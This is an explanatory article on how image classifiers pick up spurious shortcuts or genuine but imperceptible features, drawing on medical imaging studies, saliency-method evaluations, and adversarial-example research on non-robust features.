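# Predictive features humans cannot see versus spurious shortcuts in neural networks

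## What are a predictive feature, a shortcut and a feature that humans cannot see?

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters. An image classifier is a neural network that turns the pixel values of a picture into a label, such as "cow" or "pneumonia". Classifiers often get the correct label from cues that people do not notice, cannot perceive or would not think of using. Some of these cues are accidents of how people collected the pictures, while others are patterns in the world that nobody had recorded before.

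In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from American hospitals. They trained another network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it did so almost without error, partly by detecting a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Pneumonia was almost thirty times as common in the X-rays from one hospital system as in those from another, so any sign of the hospital system was also a reasonably good predictor of the disease.

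The other example comes from eye medicine. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained a network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and found that it could predict the patient's sex very well. Eye doctors cannot readily do this, and Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) report in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* that clinicians know of no distinct retinal features that separate men from women. A doctor would not have used either this cue or the metal token, but the retinal cue is, as far as anyone can tell, a fact about eyes, whereas the token is a fact about the hospital.

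### How a classifier comes to use a cue

Training starts with random parameter values. For each training picture, the network computes a prediction, and the training program compares it with the known label and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this across the whole collection. The retinal network had 22 million parameters to adjust. Nothing in this procedure refers to lungs or eyes, so the network is liable to learn any feature that reduces the error.

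A feature, in the sense that suits this process, is any function of the input that a network can use, whether or not people have a word for it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give the idea a mathematical form. A feature f maps each picture x to a number. "How furry is this picture?" is a feature, and so is a weighted sum of ten thousand pixels that has no name in any language. They scale each feature so that it has mean zero and variance one, write the label y as +1 or −1, and call the feature useful to degree ρ (with ρ above zero) if

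E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E stands for the average over a given distribution of pictures and labels. Suppose that half the X-rays in a collection show pneumonia and half carry a token, and that token and disease are both present or both absent in 80% of the pictures. Let f be +1 where there is a token and −1 where there is none. Then y · f(x) equals +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in 20%, and the average is 0.6. At a second hospital, where technicians use the token equally often for the sick and the healthy, the average is zero. The token looks the same in both places and f is the same function. Only the data have changed, which is why a predictive feature is always a feature that correlates with the correct label in a given body of data.

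On this account, an animal's tail or ears have no special status compared with any other function of the pixels that predicts the class equally well. In practice, though, a network's design and training make some features easier to learn than others. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour also predicted the class. The networks learned the colour quickly at the start of training, and the shape of the digit became dominant only later.

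### What a held-out test can and cannot detect

Developers usually check a classifier on a held-out test set, a random portion of the data that they keep out of training. This catches a network that has only memorised its training pictures. But a random split leaves the same regularities in both portions, including accidental ones, so a rule based on an accidental regularity passes the test as easily as any other rule.

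Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate a shortcut with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by position. All three do well on held-out pictures from the same source. When the researchers moved the objects to other positions, a simple network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned to go by position. A convolutional network could not have used this shortcut, because its design makes position hard to use.

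The same article gave the field its standard account of such failures, which researchers had previously described under separate names, including dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements). Geirhos and colleagues arranged decision rules in nested groups: all possible rules, those that fit the training data, those that also pass a held-out test from the same source, and those that also work on systematically different data. Shortcuts pass the same-source test but fail on the different data, while the "intended solution" works on both. Geirhos and colleagues concede, however, that which solution is intended lies "in the eye of the beholder". Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, still start from this account, and *Shortcut Learning in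 Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) likewise defines shortcut learning as reliance on input that helps only during training, although Li and colleagues observe that researchers have no unified formal definition. As a working definition, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails in the conditions where the model is meant to work. The related term "spurious correlation" covers any link between cue and label that somebody judges not to belong to the task, and researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious.

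Training can settle on such cues in two situations, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Sometimes the accidental cue carries information that the proper cue lacks, so no classifier can reach the best held-out score without it. In their example, doctors had marked the skin with surgical ink around lesions they deemed cancerous, possibly based on things the photograph does not show, and a diagnostic network came to rely heavily on the ink. In other tasks the proper cue would have been enough, but the training data do not distinguish it from the accidental one. The stars and moons task is of this second kind, since shape alone is enough to classify every case.

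D'Amour and colleagues also measured how much models with similar test scores can differ in the rules they learn. They trained five copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed, then adapted each copy twenty times to the task of rating how similar two sentences are. The hundred resulting models had nearly the same test scores, with correlations to human ratings between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how closely each model's associations between occupations and gender matched American employment statistics. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so models that a developer would have considered interchangeable relied on gender to very different degrees.

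### AUC, confounding and external validation

Researchers often report the performance of a medical classifier as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen picture from a patient with the disease than to one from a patient without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1.

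A high AUC does not show that a model has found the disease. Zech and colleagues ranked X-rays only by how common pneumonia was in each hospital system, without using the images, and reached an AUC of 0.861. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and about 80% of those without it came from the National Institutes of Health. If we pair a random X-ray with pneumonia and a random one without, about 73% of pairs have the first from Mount Sinai and the second from the National Institutes of Health, and these are ranked correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital system, so they tie and count half. Together, these pairs give an AUC of roughly 0.86.

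The hospital is a confounder here, a third factor that influences both the cue and the label and so makes them correlate even though neither causes the other. It determines which tokens and scanners leave traces in the image, and it affects how often the label is "pneumonia". Zech and colleagues give two reasons for Mount Sinai's high rate. Most of its X-rays were of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and its labelling software counted a case as positive even when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

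The usual way to look for such dependence is external validation, which means testing a model on data from a different source than its training data. A pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained on both hospital systems scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Poplin and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.97 for predicting sex from retinal photographs in two validation sets, but both sets came from the same sources as the training photographs, so this was not external validation. Korot and colleagues tested their own network on external data. Its accuracy was 86.5% on held-out photographs and 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where it reached 85.4% in eyes with no disease at the fovea, the centre of sharpest vision. The cue kept much of its predictive value, at least at that hospital.

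An external test can mislead in both directions. A lower score may only mean that the new hospital has harder cases or less reliable labels, and a good score may rest on a cue that is present everywhere but useless. For example, X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show the chest drain that doctors inserted to treat it, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the drain. Since hospitals generally use these drains, the network could pass many external tests and then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. The cue has to hold in the conditions where the network will be used, and data from a new source only approximates those conditions.

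### Visibility and stability

Whether people can see a cue is separate from whether its link to the label holds outside the training data, so there are four possible combinations.

| | The link holds outside the training data | The link fails outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **People can see the cue** | An animal's outline, as a cue to the kind of animal | Grass, as a cue to a cow |
| **People cannot see the cue** | Whatever in a retinal photograph indicates sex | Traces of camera settings and file compression, as cues to the object in the picture |

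Grass predicts cows as long as the pictures are taken in pastures. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that did well on ordinary cow pictures but failed when the cow stood on a beach. In a less familiar case, *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports that vision networks systematically encode details of how a camera took a picture and how software processed it, even when the effect is subtle or imperceptible to the eye. These traces improved object recognition when they happened to correlate with the object labels and worsened it when they conflicted with them. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) tests many such attributes, including compression quality, sharpening, exposure time and camera make.

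The columns are less distinct than a table suggests, because stability is a matter of degree and is always relative to a particular change. Grass is a decent cue on most farms, and the retinal cue has worked in a test at one outside hospital, which does not show that it works everywhere.

A feature that humans cannot see is not necessarily spurious. People often assume it is, because they tend to check a model by asking whether its cues make sense to them. Some researchers' definitions come close to making the same assumption. Li and colleagues list a line of work that counts a feature as a shortcut whenever it is brittle under adversarial changes, which are slight and usually imperceptible alterations that make a network misclassify its input. But brittleness does not show where a feature comes from. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many brittle features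 respond to small parts of meaningful things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and have little to do with quirks of the dataset. Features that people can easily see can also be spurious, as the grass, the surgical ink and the chest drain are.

### Four ways of being invisible

A human-invisible feature is a predictive feature that people, including experts, do not use without help. The reasons can be quite different.

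The pattern may lie below the threshold of the senses. Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that the results were nearly indistinguishable from the originals, and gave them new labels that looked simply wrong to a person. A network trained on these pictures nevertheless classified ordinary, unaltered photographs with good accuracy. The faint alterations must therefore have carried information about the labels, and no amount of staring would have brought it out. (The ordinary photographs came from the original dataset, so the experiment does not establish that the faint patterns hold elsewhere.)

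Other cues are easy to see once somebody looks. At Mount Sinai, a network separated X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Zech and colleagues found out why only when they went through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with light and dark reversed and with distinctive text on them. Nobody had noticed these differences because a radiologist reading an X-ray has no reason to attend to them.

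A cue can also consist of parts that people can see individually but do not combine. In a retinal photograph, an eye doctor can observe or measure many quantities, such as the angles of the blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the intensity of the colour around it. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work in which the same researchers fed such measurements into a regression, a formula that gives each one a weight and adds them up. Few people could do that calculation by eye, but it identified the sex of young adults with an AUC of about 0.78.

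Finally, people may see the whole pattern but lack a concept for it. A medical student and an experienced radiologist see the same grey patches in an X-ray, but only the radiologist has learned to group them as signs of a disease. The sex cue in the retina may be of this type, but the evidence does not yet settle it. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites psychophysical evidence that ophthalmologists cannot tell sex from these photographs above chance, but they would also fail if the cue were too faint to see or too scattered to combine. Korot and colleagues lean towards faintness. Their network was still right in 77% of photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade, and they suggest that it responds to small variations in brightness that people probably cannot distinguish. Teaching could supply a missing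 concept but not a missing sensation, so one way to find out is to train people on labelled photographs and see whether they improve.

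## How is a shortcut exposed, and how far can the exposure be trusted?

A trained network outputs a label or a score but not the cue behind it, so researchers have to infer the cue. Calling that cue a shortcut means claiming that the model relies on it and that its link to the label will fail where people intend to use the model, but few methods can support both claims.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple case in an image classifier of an older type than today's neural networks. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a standard photograph collection carried a line of text naming their source. The researchers computed heat maps for the classifier, and the maps highlighted this text. When they removed the text, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture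 of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. These edits confirmed that the classifier relied on the text, which the heat maps had only suggested.

### What a saliency map shows

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that are estimated to have influenced the output most. Most versions start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one pixel changes slightly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used a version called Expected Gradients, which gives pixel i of a picture x the score

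φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

Here f is the model's output, x′ is a comparison picture drawn at random from a reference set, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. In effect, the program gradually blends the comparison picture into the real one, records how sensitive the output is to the pixel at each step, and multiplies this by the difference in that pixel between the two pictures. The score therefore measures the pixel's contribution relative to the reference set, which in this study consisted of X-rays without COVID-19.

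The models under study had an unusually bad training set. Early in the pandemic, many groups took X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one collection and X-rays of patients without it from another, so every systematic difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a set from 408 positive images, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the US National Institutes of Health. The models' saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted laterality markers (letters or tokens that label the left or right side of the body), the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In one positive X-ray, the diaphragm was the only highlighted region.

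A map of this kind shows a location, and many different features can share one location. If the map highlights the lungs, the model may be responding to the cloudy patches that pneumonia causes, or to the contrast or sharpness of the whole picture, which depends on the scanner and the software and changes the lung pixels along with all the others. DeGrave and colleagues point out that their method is mathematically guaranteed to give importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones, but this guarantee doesn't cover which property of those pixels matters.

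Other picture-based methods have similar trouble. Activation maximisation starts with a picture of noise and adjusts it to excite one unit of the network as strongly as possible. In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) used it on ordinary photographs to look for dataset biases, with encouraging results, but found that its simple form gave too little insight into networks for medical images.

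Lapuschkin and colleagues had labels, so they could ask why a network classified a picture as a horse. Many current systems begin with unsupervised learning, in which a network learns a general description of pictures without labels and developers later build classifiers on top of it. In *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) adapted explanation methods to such networks and found widespread reliance on irrelevant cues. In medical and industrial examples, classifiers built on these networks lost accuracy when the data shifted in plausible ways. The working definition of a shortcut fits these cases awkwardly because there is no label to predict until somebody adds a task. One flawed description can then affect every classifier built on it.

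### Editing the suspected cue

The next step is to change the cue, leave the rest of the image alone and see whether the output changes. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the output in log odds, where zero means even odds and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the pair they show, the output for the negative X-ray rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from odds of about one in a million to roughly even odds. The output for the positive X-ray fell from 10.00 to 4.37. Despite this large drop, the output still indicated COVID-19 with near certainty, so the marker was evidently one cue among several.

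Any edit disturbs a picture, and a network may react to the disturbance itself. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and calculated an empirical p-value, (r + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of random swaps and r is the number that had a stronger effect than the marker. r was 0 for the positive X-ray and 4 for the negative one. They tested posture in the same way. The positive X-rays tended to show the shoulders at the upper border, and moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners raised its log odds by about 6.5, more than nearly all random patches did.

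Occlusion covers a region instead of replacing it, which is simpler but riskier. The training data contains nothing like a black rectangle, so the rectangle itself may change the output. An unchanged output is also weak evidence, because another part of the picture may carry the same information. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, the journal version of their study of hospital X-rays, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) divided each image into 49 regions. On average, a network could identify the National Institutes of Health as the source with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 of these regions. Covering the metal token in the corner would have left most of that information in place.

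Editing by hand also requires knowing which feature to test. To search more widely, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce pictures that another network cannot tell from real ones. One network turned negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, a second did the reverse, and a penalty kept each altered picture close to its original. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders of the image. The COVID-19 classifiers usually assigned these altered pictures to the opposite class. The alterations together were therefore enough to reverse the diagnosis, but the test does not show how much each contributed, and the cloudiness is a genuine sign of disease.

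### Predicting the cue from the image

Researchers can also test whether an image contains the suspected cue by training a network to predict it. For example, Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. Even in the smallest collection, from Indiana, it identified 95.6% of the X-rays correctly.

In *The Risk of Shortcutting in Deep Learning Algorithms for Medical Imaging Research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, although nobody thinks either habit is visible in a knee. The researchers linked these results to confounding variables that can be detected in the images, such as the clinic where the patient was X-rayed, and found that preprocessing the images was not enough to remove the traces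 of these variables. Some of the predictions might still hold up elsewhere. Knees differ between men and women, so where men drink more beer, an X-ray will carry some real information about beer drinking, but this would not show that beer changes the knee.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a more recent approach. It uses "shortcut detectives", networks that each respond to one image property and that the researchers check before use. If a detective can separate COVID-19 X-rays from the others with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, that is evidence that its property could serve as a shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely shared collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain shortcuts that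 the detectives were not built to find, such as markers or posture.

All of these tests show that a cue is available, but not that a disease model uses it. People retelling the pneumonia study can easily miss this distinction. The metal token helped one network identify hospitals, but that does not show that the pneumonia network used it. Similarly, showing that a network can read a patient's race from an X-ray does not show that it uses race to make a diagnosis.

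### Retraining with the link changed

Zech and colleagues changed the training data to test whether the pneumonia network was using any clues to which hospital an X-ray came from. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the National Institutes of Health. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the two hospital systems varied. They trained a network on each set and tested it on new X-rays from the same two systems and on X-rays from Indiana.

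| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the National Institutes of Health | AUC on the two training systems | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored on X-rays from the training hospitals, but none of the improvement carried over to Indiana. When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the two scores were almost the same. The Indiana scores alone would be weak evidence, since only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia and the margins of error are wide. But the rise in scores at the training hospitals is large, and the experiment's design leaves few explanations other than the network using the hospital as a shortcut.

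An easier version of this test scores the network on each hospital system separately, which requires neither retraining nor an outside hospital. Zech and colleagues' original pneumonia network scored 0.931 on X-rays from both systems together, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on those of the National Institutes of Health alone. Recognizing the hospital system cannot help the network rank patients within that system, so the advantage disappeared.

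Retraining can also discourage a model from using a cue. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia classifier trained to be insensitive to view position, meaning whether the X-ray beam passed through the chest from the front or the back. It did better at outside hospitals than a standard model. This suggests that relying on view position had hurt the standard model's performance, although retraining can alter other features too. The method also requires the cue to vary among X-rays with the same diagnosis. If all the positive X-rays come from one source and all the negative ones from another, as in the early COVID-19 sets, a model that ignored every trace of the source would have to ignore the diagnosis as well.

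Tsoy and Konstantinov used retraining to find where in a network a shortcut is located. They planted cues in three image datasets: a handwritten digit in the corner, a background that matched the type of bird, and a link between hair colour and gender. Then they trained networks in which some blocks of layers learned from the altered images and the others from clean ones, keeping the rest of the training the same. They wanted to explain the increase in errors on clean test images. For one network, VGG-11, the most predictive corner digit raised the error rate from 7.2% to 52.4%.

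No single block accounted for the whole increase in errors. The networks learned the corner digit in relatively early blocks and the link with gender in later ones. When only the final layer learned from clean pictures, and all the earlier blocks learned from pictures with the most predictive cues, between 67% and 88% of the extra errors disappeared in the networks whose training had started from an existing image model. The earlier blocks therefore still held most of the information needed to recognise the object, but the final layer had not used it. This is direct evidence that finding information inside a network does not show that its output depends on that information. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that their measurements helped to predict which adjustments to particular layers would work. But the pattern varied so much between datasets and network designs that a general repair is unlikely,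 and they advise choosing the adjustment case by case.

### What a fall at another hospital means

External validation helps test whether a suspected shortcut will fail on data from new sources. DeGrave and colleagues' networks had AUCs of about 0.99 on new X-rays from their own sources, but only 0.70 or 0.76 on external X-rays, depending on which of two datasets the researchers had used for training. The networks had lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. The drop was similar for the second dataset, even though its positive and negative X-rays came from the same Spanish region and the researchers had expected it to contain fewer misleading cues.

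A fall in performance can have other causes, and the researchers checked several. Simpler networks did no better, which counts against the idea that the models were too complex. A positive label might also have meant different things in the two datasets, because published X-rays tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, and the performance gap remained. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they audited hundreds of models, and Janizek said that better data had a much larger effect than a new network design.

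A model can lose accuracy even on other data from the same institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of X-rays collected at one institution over overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on one set and 0.67 on the other. In *Elbow trauma in children*, two models for detecting injuries on X-rays scored 0.983 and 0.975 on internal data, but 0.916 and 0.793 on 120 outside patients. The weaker model had begun to flag healthy elbows as injured. It is unclear from these results whether it had learned a shortcut or its threshold suited a different population. Other models' scores fall only slightly. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies from 2022 to 2025, includes a chest-scan model that went from 0.91 to 0.90 and a prostate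 model that went from 0.95 to 0.91.

Misleading cues other than the chest drain can also survive an external test. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the original and the new hospitals, a model could gain accuracy from sex alone. Differences in patients' posture also recurred across their two datasets. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease. This conclusion is less secure than the rest of their argument, because they showed that such cues could contribute to the external score but did not measure how much they contributed.

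### Testing the saliency maps

A saliency map can look convincing whether or not it reflects what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and they separately trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. A method that explains what a network has learned should produce a different map after either change. Plain gradients and the Grad-CAM method passed. Guided backpropagation, which produces sharp pictures, hardly changed when the higher layers became random. Some of its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

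Later work disputed how much these tests prove. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) used simple tasks of their own to show that some of the failures may have come from the choice of tasks and not from the methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) argued in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that even a faithful map should change only to a limited extent when the upper layers are randomized, because units that respond strongly in the untouched lower layers will probably still affect the output. They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps can score very well. The tests can therefore raise doubts about a method, but a method that passes may still be wrong about a particular model.

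A more demanding test is to plant a cue, confirm that the model depends on it, and see whether the explanation reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. The explanation methods they tried were ineffective at detecting the cue when the user did not know what to look for, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a slightly blurred background. Saliency methods also sometimes pointed to a planted cue in models that did not rely on it.

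### False accusations and false clearances

That experiment produced both errors an audit can make. The first is to blame a harmless cue. DeGrave and colleagues treated the diaphragm and the outline of the heart as likely confounders, partly because radiologists do not routinely use them to assess COVID-19. This suspicion was reasonable in their data because the two collections had been assembled so differently, but by the same reasoning, an auditor would also suspect any real sign of disease that radiologists had not yet discovered.

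*An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* describes a model that flagged 17 of 38 X-rays the original radiologist had marked as normal, all from patients with laboratory-confirmed COVID-19. Most radiologists in the study also failed to find signs of the disease in these images. Their failure doesn't show whether the model detected changes too faint for people to see or picked up some trace of how the hospital handled patients it already suspected of being infected.

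The opposite error is to conclude that a model uses no shortcuts because its heat map looks sensible. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used a network to isolate the lungs before classifying the images. Their heat maps matched the areas that radiologists had marked as potentially important, but they still found signs of database bias when they compared internal and external results. Restricting a model to the lungs removes markers and shoulders, but it leaves contrast, sharpness and every other property that the lung pixels share with the rest of the image.

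### What makes an exposure convincing

The strongest evidence of a shortcut combines two results for the same model and cue. First, changing only the cue in an image changes the model's output more than comparable random changes do. Second, accuracy falls on data where the cue no longer goes with the label, but holds up on otherwise similar data where it still does. With only the first result, the cue may be a reliable one, and with only the second, we don't know which cue caused the drop.

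When researchers plant a cue, they control its link to the label, so they can easily identify the shortcut and measure how much accuracy depends on it. Hospital data rarely allow both. Zech and colleagues broke the link between hospital and disease and measured the resulting loss of accuracy, but they could not identify all the traces the network used to recognise the hospital. DeGrave and colleagues showed that particular markers changed the network's output and that accuracy fell at other hospitals, but not how much of the fall was due to the markers. To measure that, they would have needed X-rays from one hospital that used both kinds of marker equally often for patients with and without COVID-19.

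## Are the non-robust features behind adversarial examples real patterns in the data?

For most of the shortcuts described so far, someone eventually identified the feature the network was using, such as a token, a line of text, or a shoulder at the edge of an X-ray. Adversarial examples are harder to explain because nobody can say what the network is responding to. In a typical case, a network labels a photograph "dog", then labels it "cat" after someone adds what looks like noise, usually too faint for people to notice.

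An attacker computes this layer with the same tools that trained the network, but keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels, either to increase the error that training reduced or to raise the score of a chosen wrong label. The usual method, projected gradient descent, changes the pixels in many small steps and trims the total change after each one to keep it within a limit. Colour values in a digital picture run from 0 to 255, and a common limit is 8/255, so no value may move by more than 8. The resulting layer often fools other networks too, including ones with a different design, which researchers call transfer.

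Ilyas and colleagues proposed that neural networks rely on faint patterns that predict the label on ordinary pictures, and that adversarial attacks alter those patterns. For some years before that, researchers had tended to regard adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the very large number of pixels or by chance fluctuations in the training data. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, standard photograph collections contain many predictive features that people cannot see; otherwise, the attacks may reveal only flaws in a particular network.

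### Useful features and robustly useful ones

A feature f is useful, in the definition given earlier, if E[y · f(x)] is at least some positive number ρ. Ilyas and colleagues call it robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change that an attacker may make:

E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here δ is the change to the picture, Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to picture x, and γ is a positive number. For each picture, the attacker picks the δ that pushes the feature furthest from the correct label, and the formula averages the feature's remaining agreement with that label. A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but fails the second for every γ of zero or more.

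A feature can predict the class very well and still fail when an attacker shifts it slightly. In an invented example, cue A averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Cue B averages +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If both follow a bell curve and a classifier goes by the sign of one cue, A alone gives 84% accuracy and B alone gives 99.4%, because B's averages are two and a half standard deviations from zero and A's are only one. If an attacker then shifts each cue by 0.1 against the correct label, A's average for the first class drops from 1 to 0.9 and its accuracy falls to about 82%, while B's average moves from 0.05 to −0.05 and its accuracy falls to about 0.6%. When the cues are rescaled to the variance of one that the definition requires, the shift lowers A's usefulness from 0.71 to 0.64 and B's from 0.93 to −0.93.

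A cue like B could be an average over thousands of pixels, each slightly brighter in one class than in the other. Averaging removes most of the random variation, so the small difference becomes reliable. But if an attacker brightens or darkens every pixel a little, the average shifts by just as much.

Using B makes a classifier more accurate on ordinary pictures. If the two cues vary independently within each class, the best weighting multiplies each by its average divided by its variance, which gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 125. The combination is right 99.6% of the time on ordinary pictures and about 2% of the time after the attack. A classifier that used only A would never be right more than 84% of the time, but the attack would hardly change its accuracy. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on unaltered pictures, so it favors the classifier that uses both cues.

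### Training on what a robust network uses

There is no list of the features a real network uses, so Ilyas and colleagues had to remove the non-robust ones from a set of pictures indirectly. They started with a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which the program searches for the worst allowed change to each picture and then adjusts the parameters to classify the altered picture correctly. Such a network should rely mostly on robust features. The values in its second-to-last layer summarize those features, since the final layer only takes weighted sums of these values.

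For each training picture, the researchers took a second picture at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's summary of it closely matched the summary of the first. They gave the adjusted picture the first one's label, so any feature the robust network used was about as predictive as before. Features it ignored still came from the random second picture, so they should no longer have predicted the label. The researchers then trained a new network on these "robustified" pictures in the ordinary way, with no attacker involved, and tested it on ordinary photographs with and without attacks. As a control, they built another set in the same way using an ordinary network's summaries.

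*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and obtained these accuracies.

| How the network was trained | Ordinary photographs | Attack of 3/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
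| Ordinary training, robustified pictures | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary training, control pictures | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Changing only the training pictures raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 3.7% to 42.2%. Ilyas and colleagues concluded from their own version of the experiment that vulnerability comes partly from the data, not only from the training method. But the improvement disappears under the stronger attack, and critics later emphasized this gap.

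### Training on labels that look wrong

The second experiment tested whether the brittle features predict anything on their own. Ilyas and colleagues took each training picture, chose a target class, and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the picture to that class. They then relabelled the picture with the target class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a fresh network on these relabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

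They chose the targets in two ways. In one version, each target was random, so the visible content of a picture gave almost no information about its new label. In the other, a fixed rule sent each class to another class. If the rule sends dogs to "cat", every picture labelled "cat" in the training set shows a dog, so a network that learned from visible content would call ordinary dogs cats and get nearly every ordinary picture wrong.

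| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% and 33.4% when they repeated the two versions on CIFAR-10.

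The result in the bottom row is more surprising. In training, the new network had a strong, visible and perfectly consistent cue that pointed to the wrong answer on the test. It still did far better than chance, so it must have learned other features from the perturbations. Those features must also occur in ordinary photographs, because the test pictures were unperturbed. If the perturbations had merely exploited a defect in the first network, the new network would have learned nothing from them about unaltered dogs and cats.

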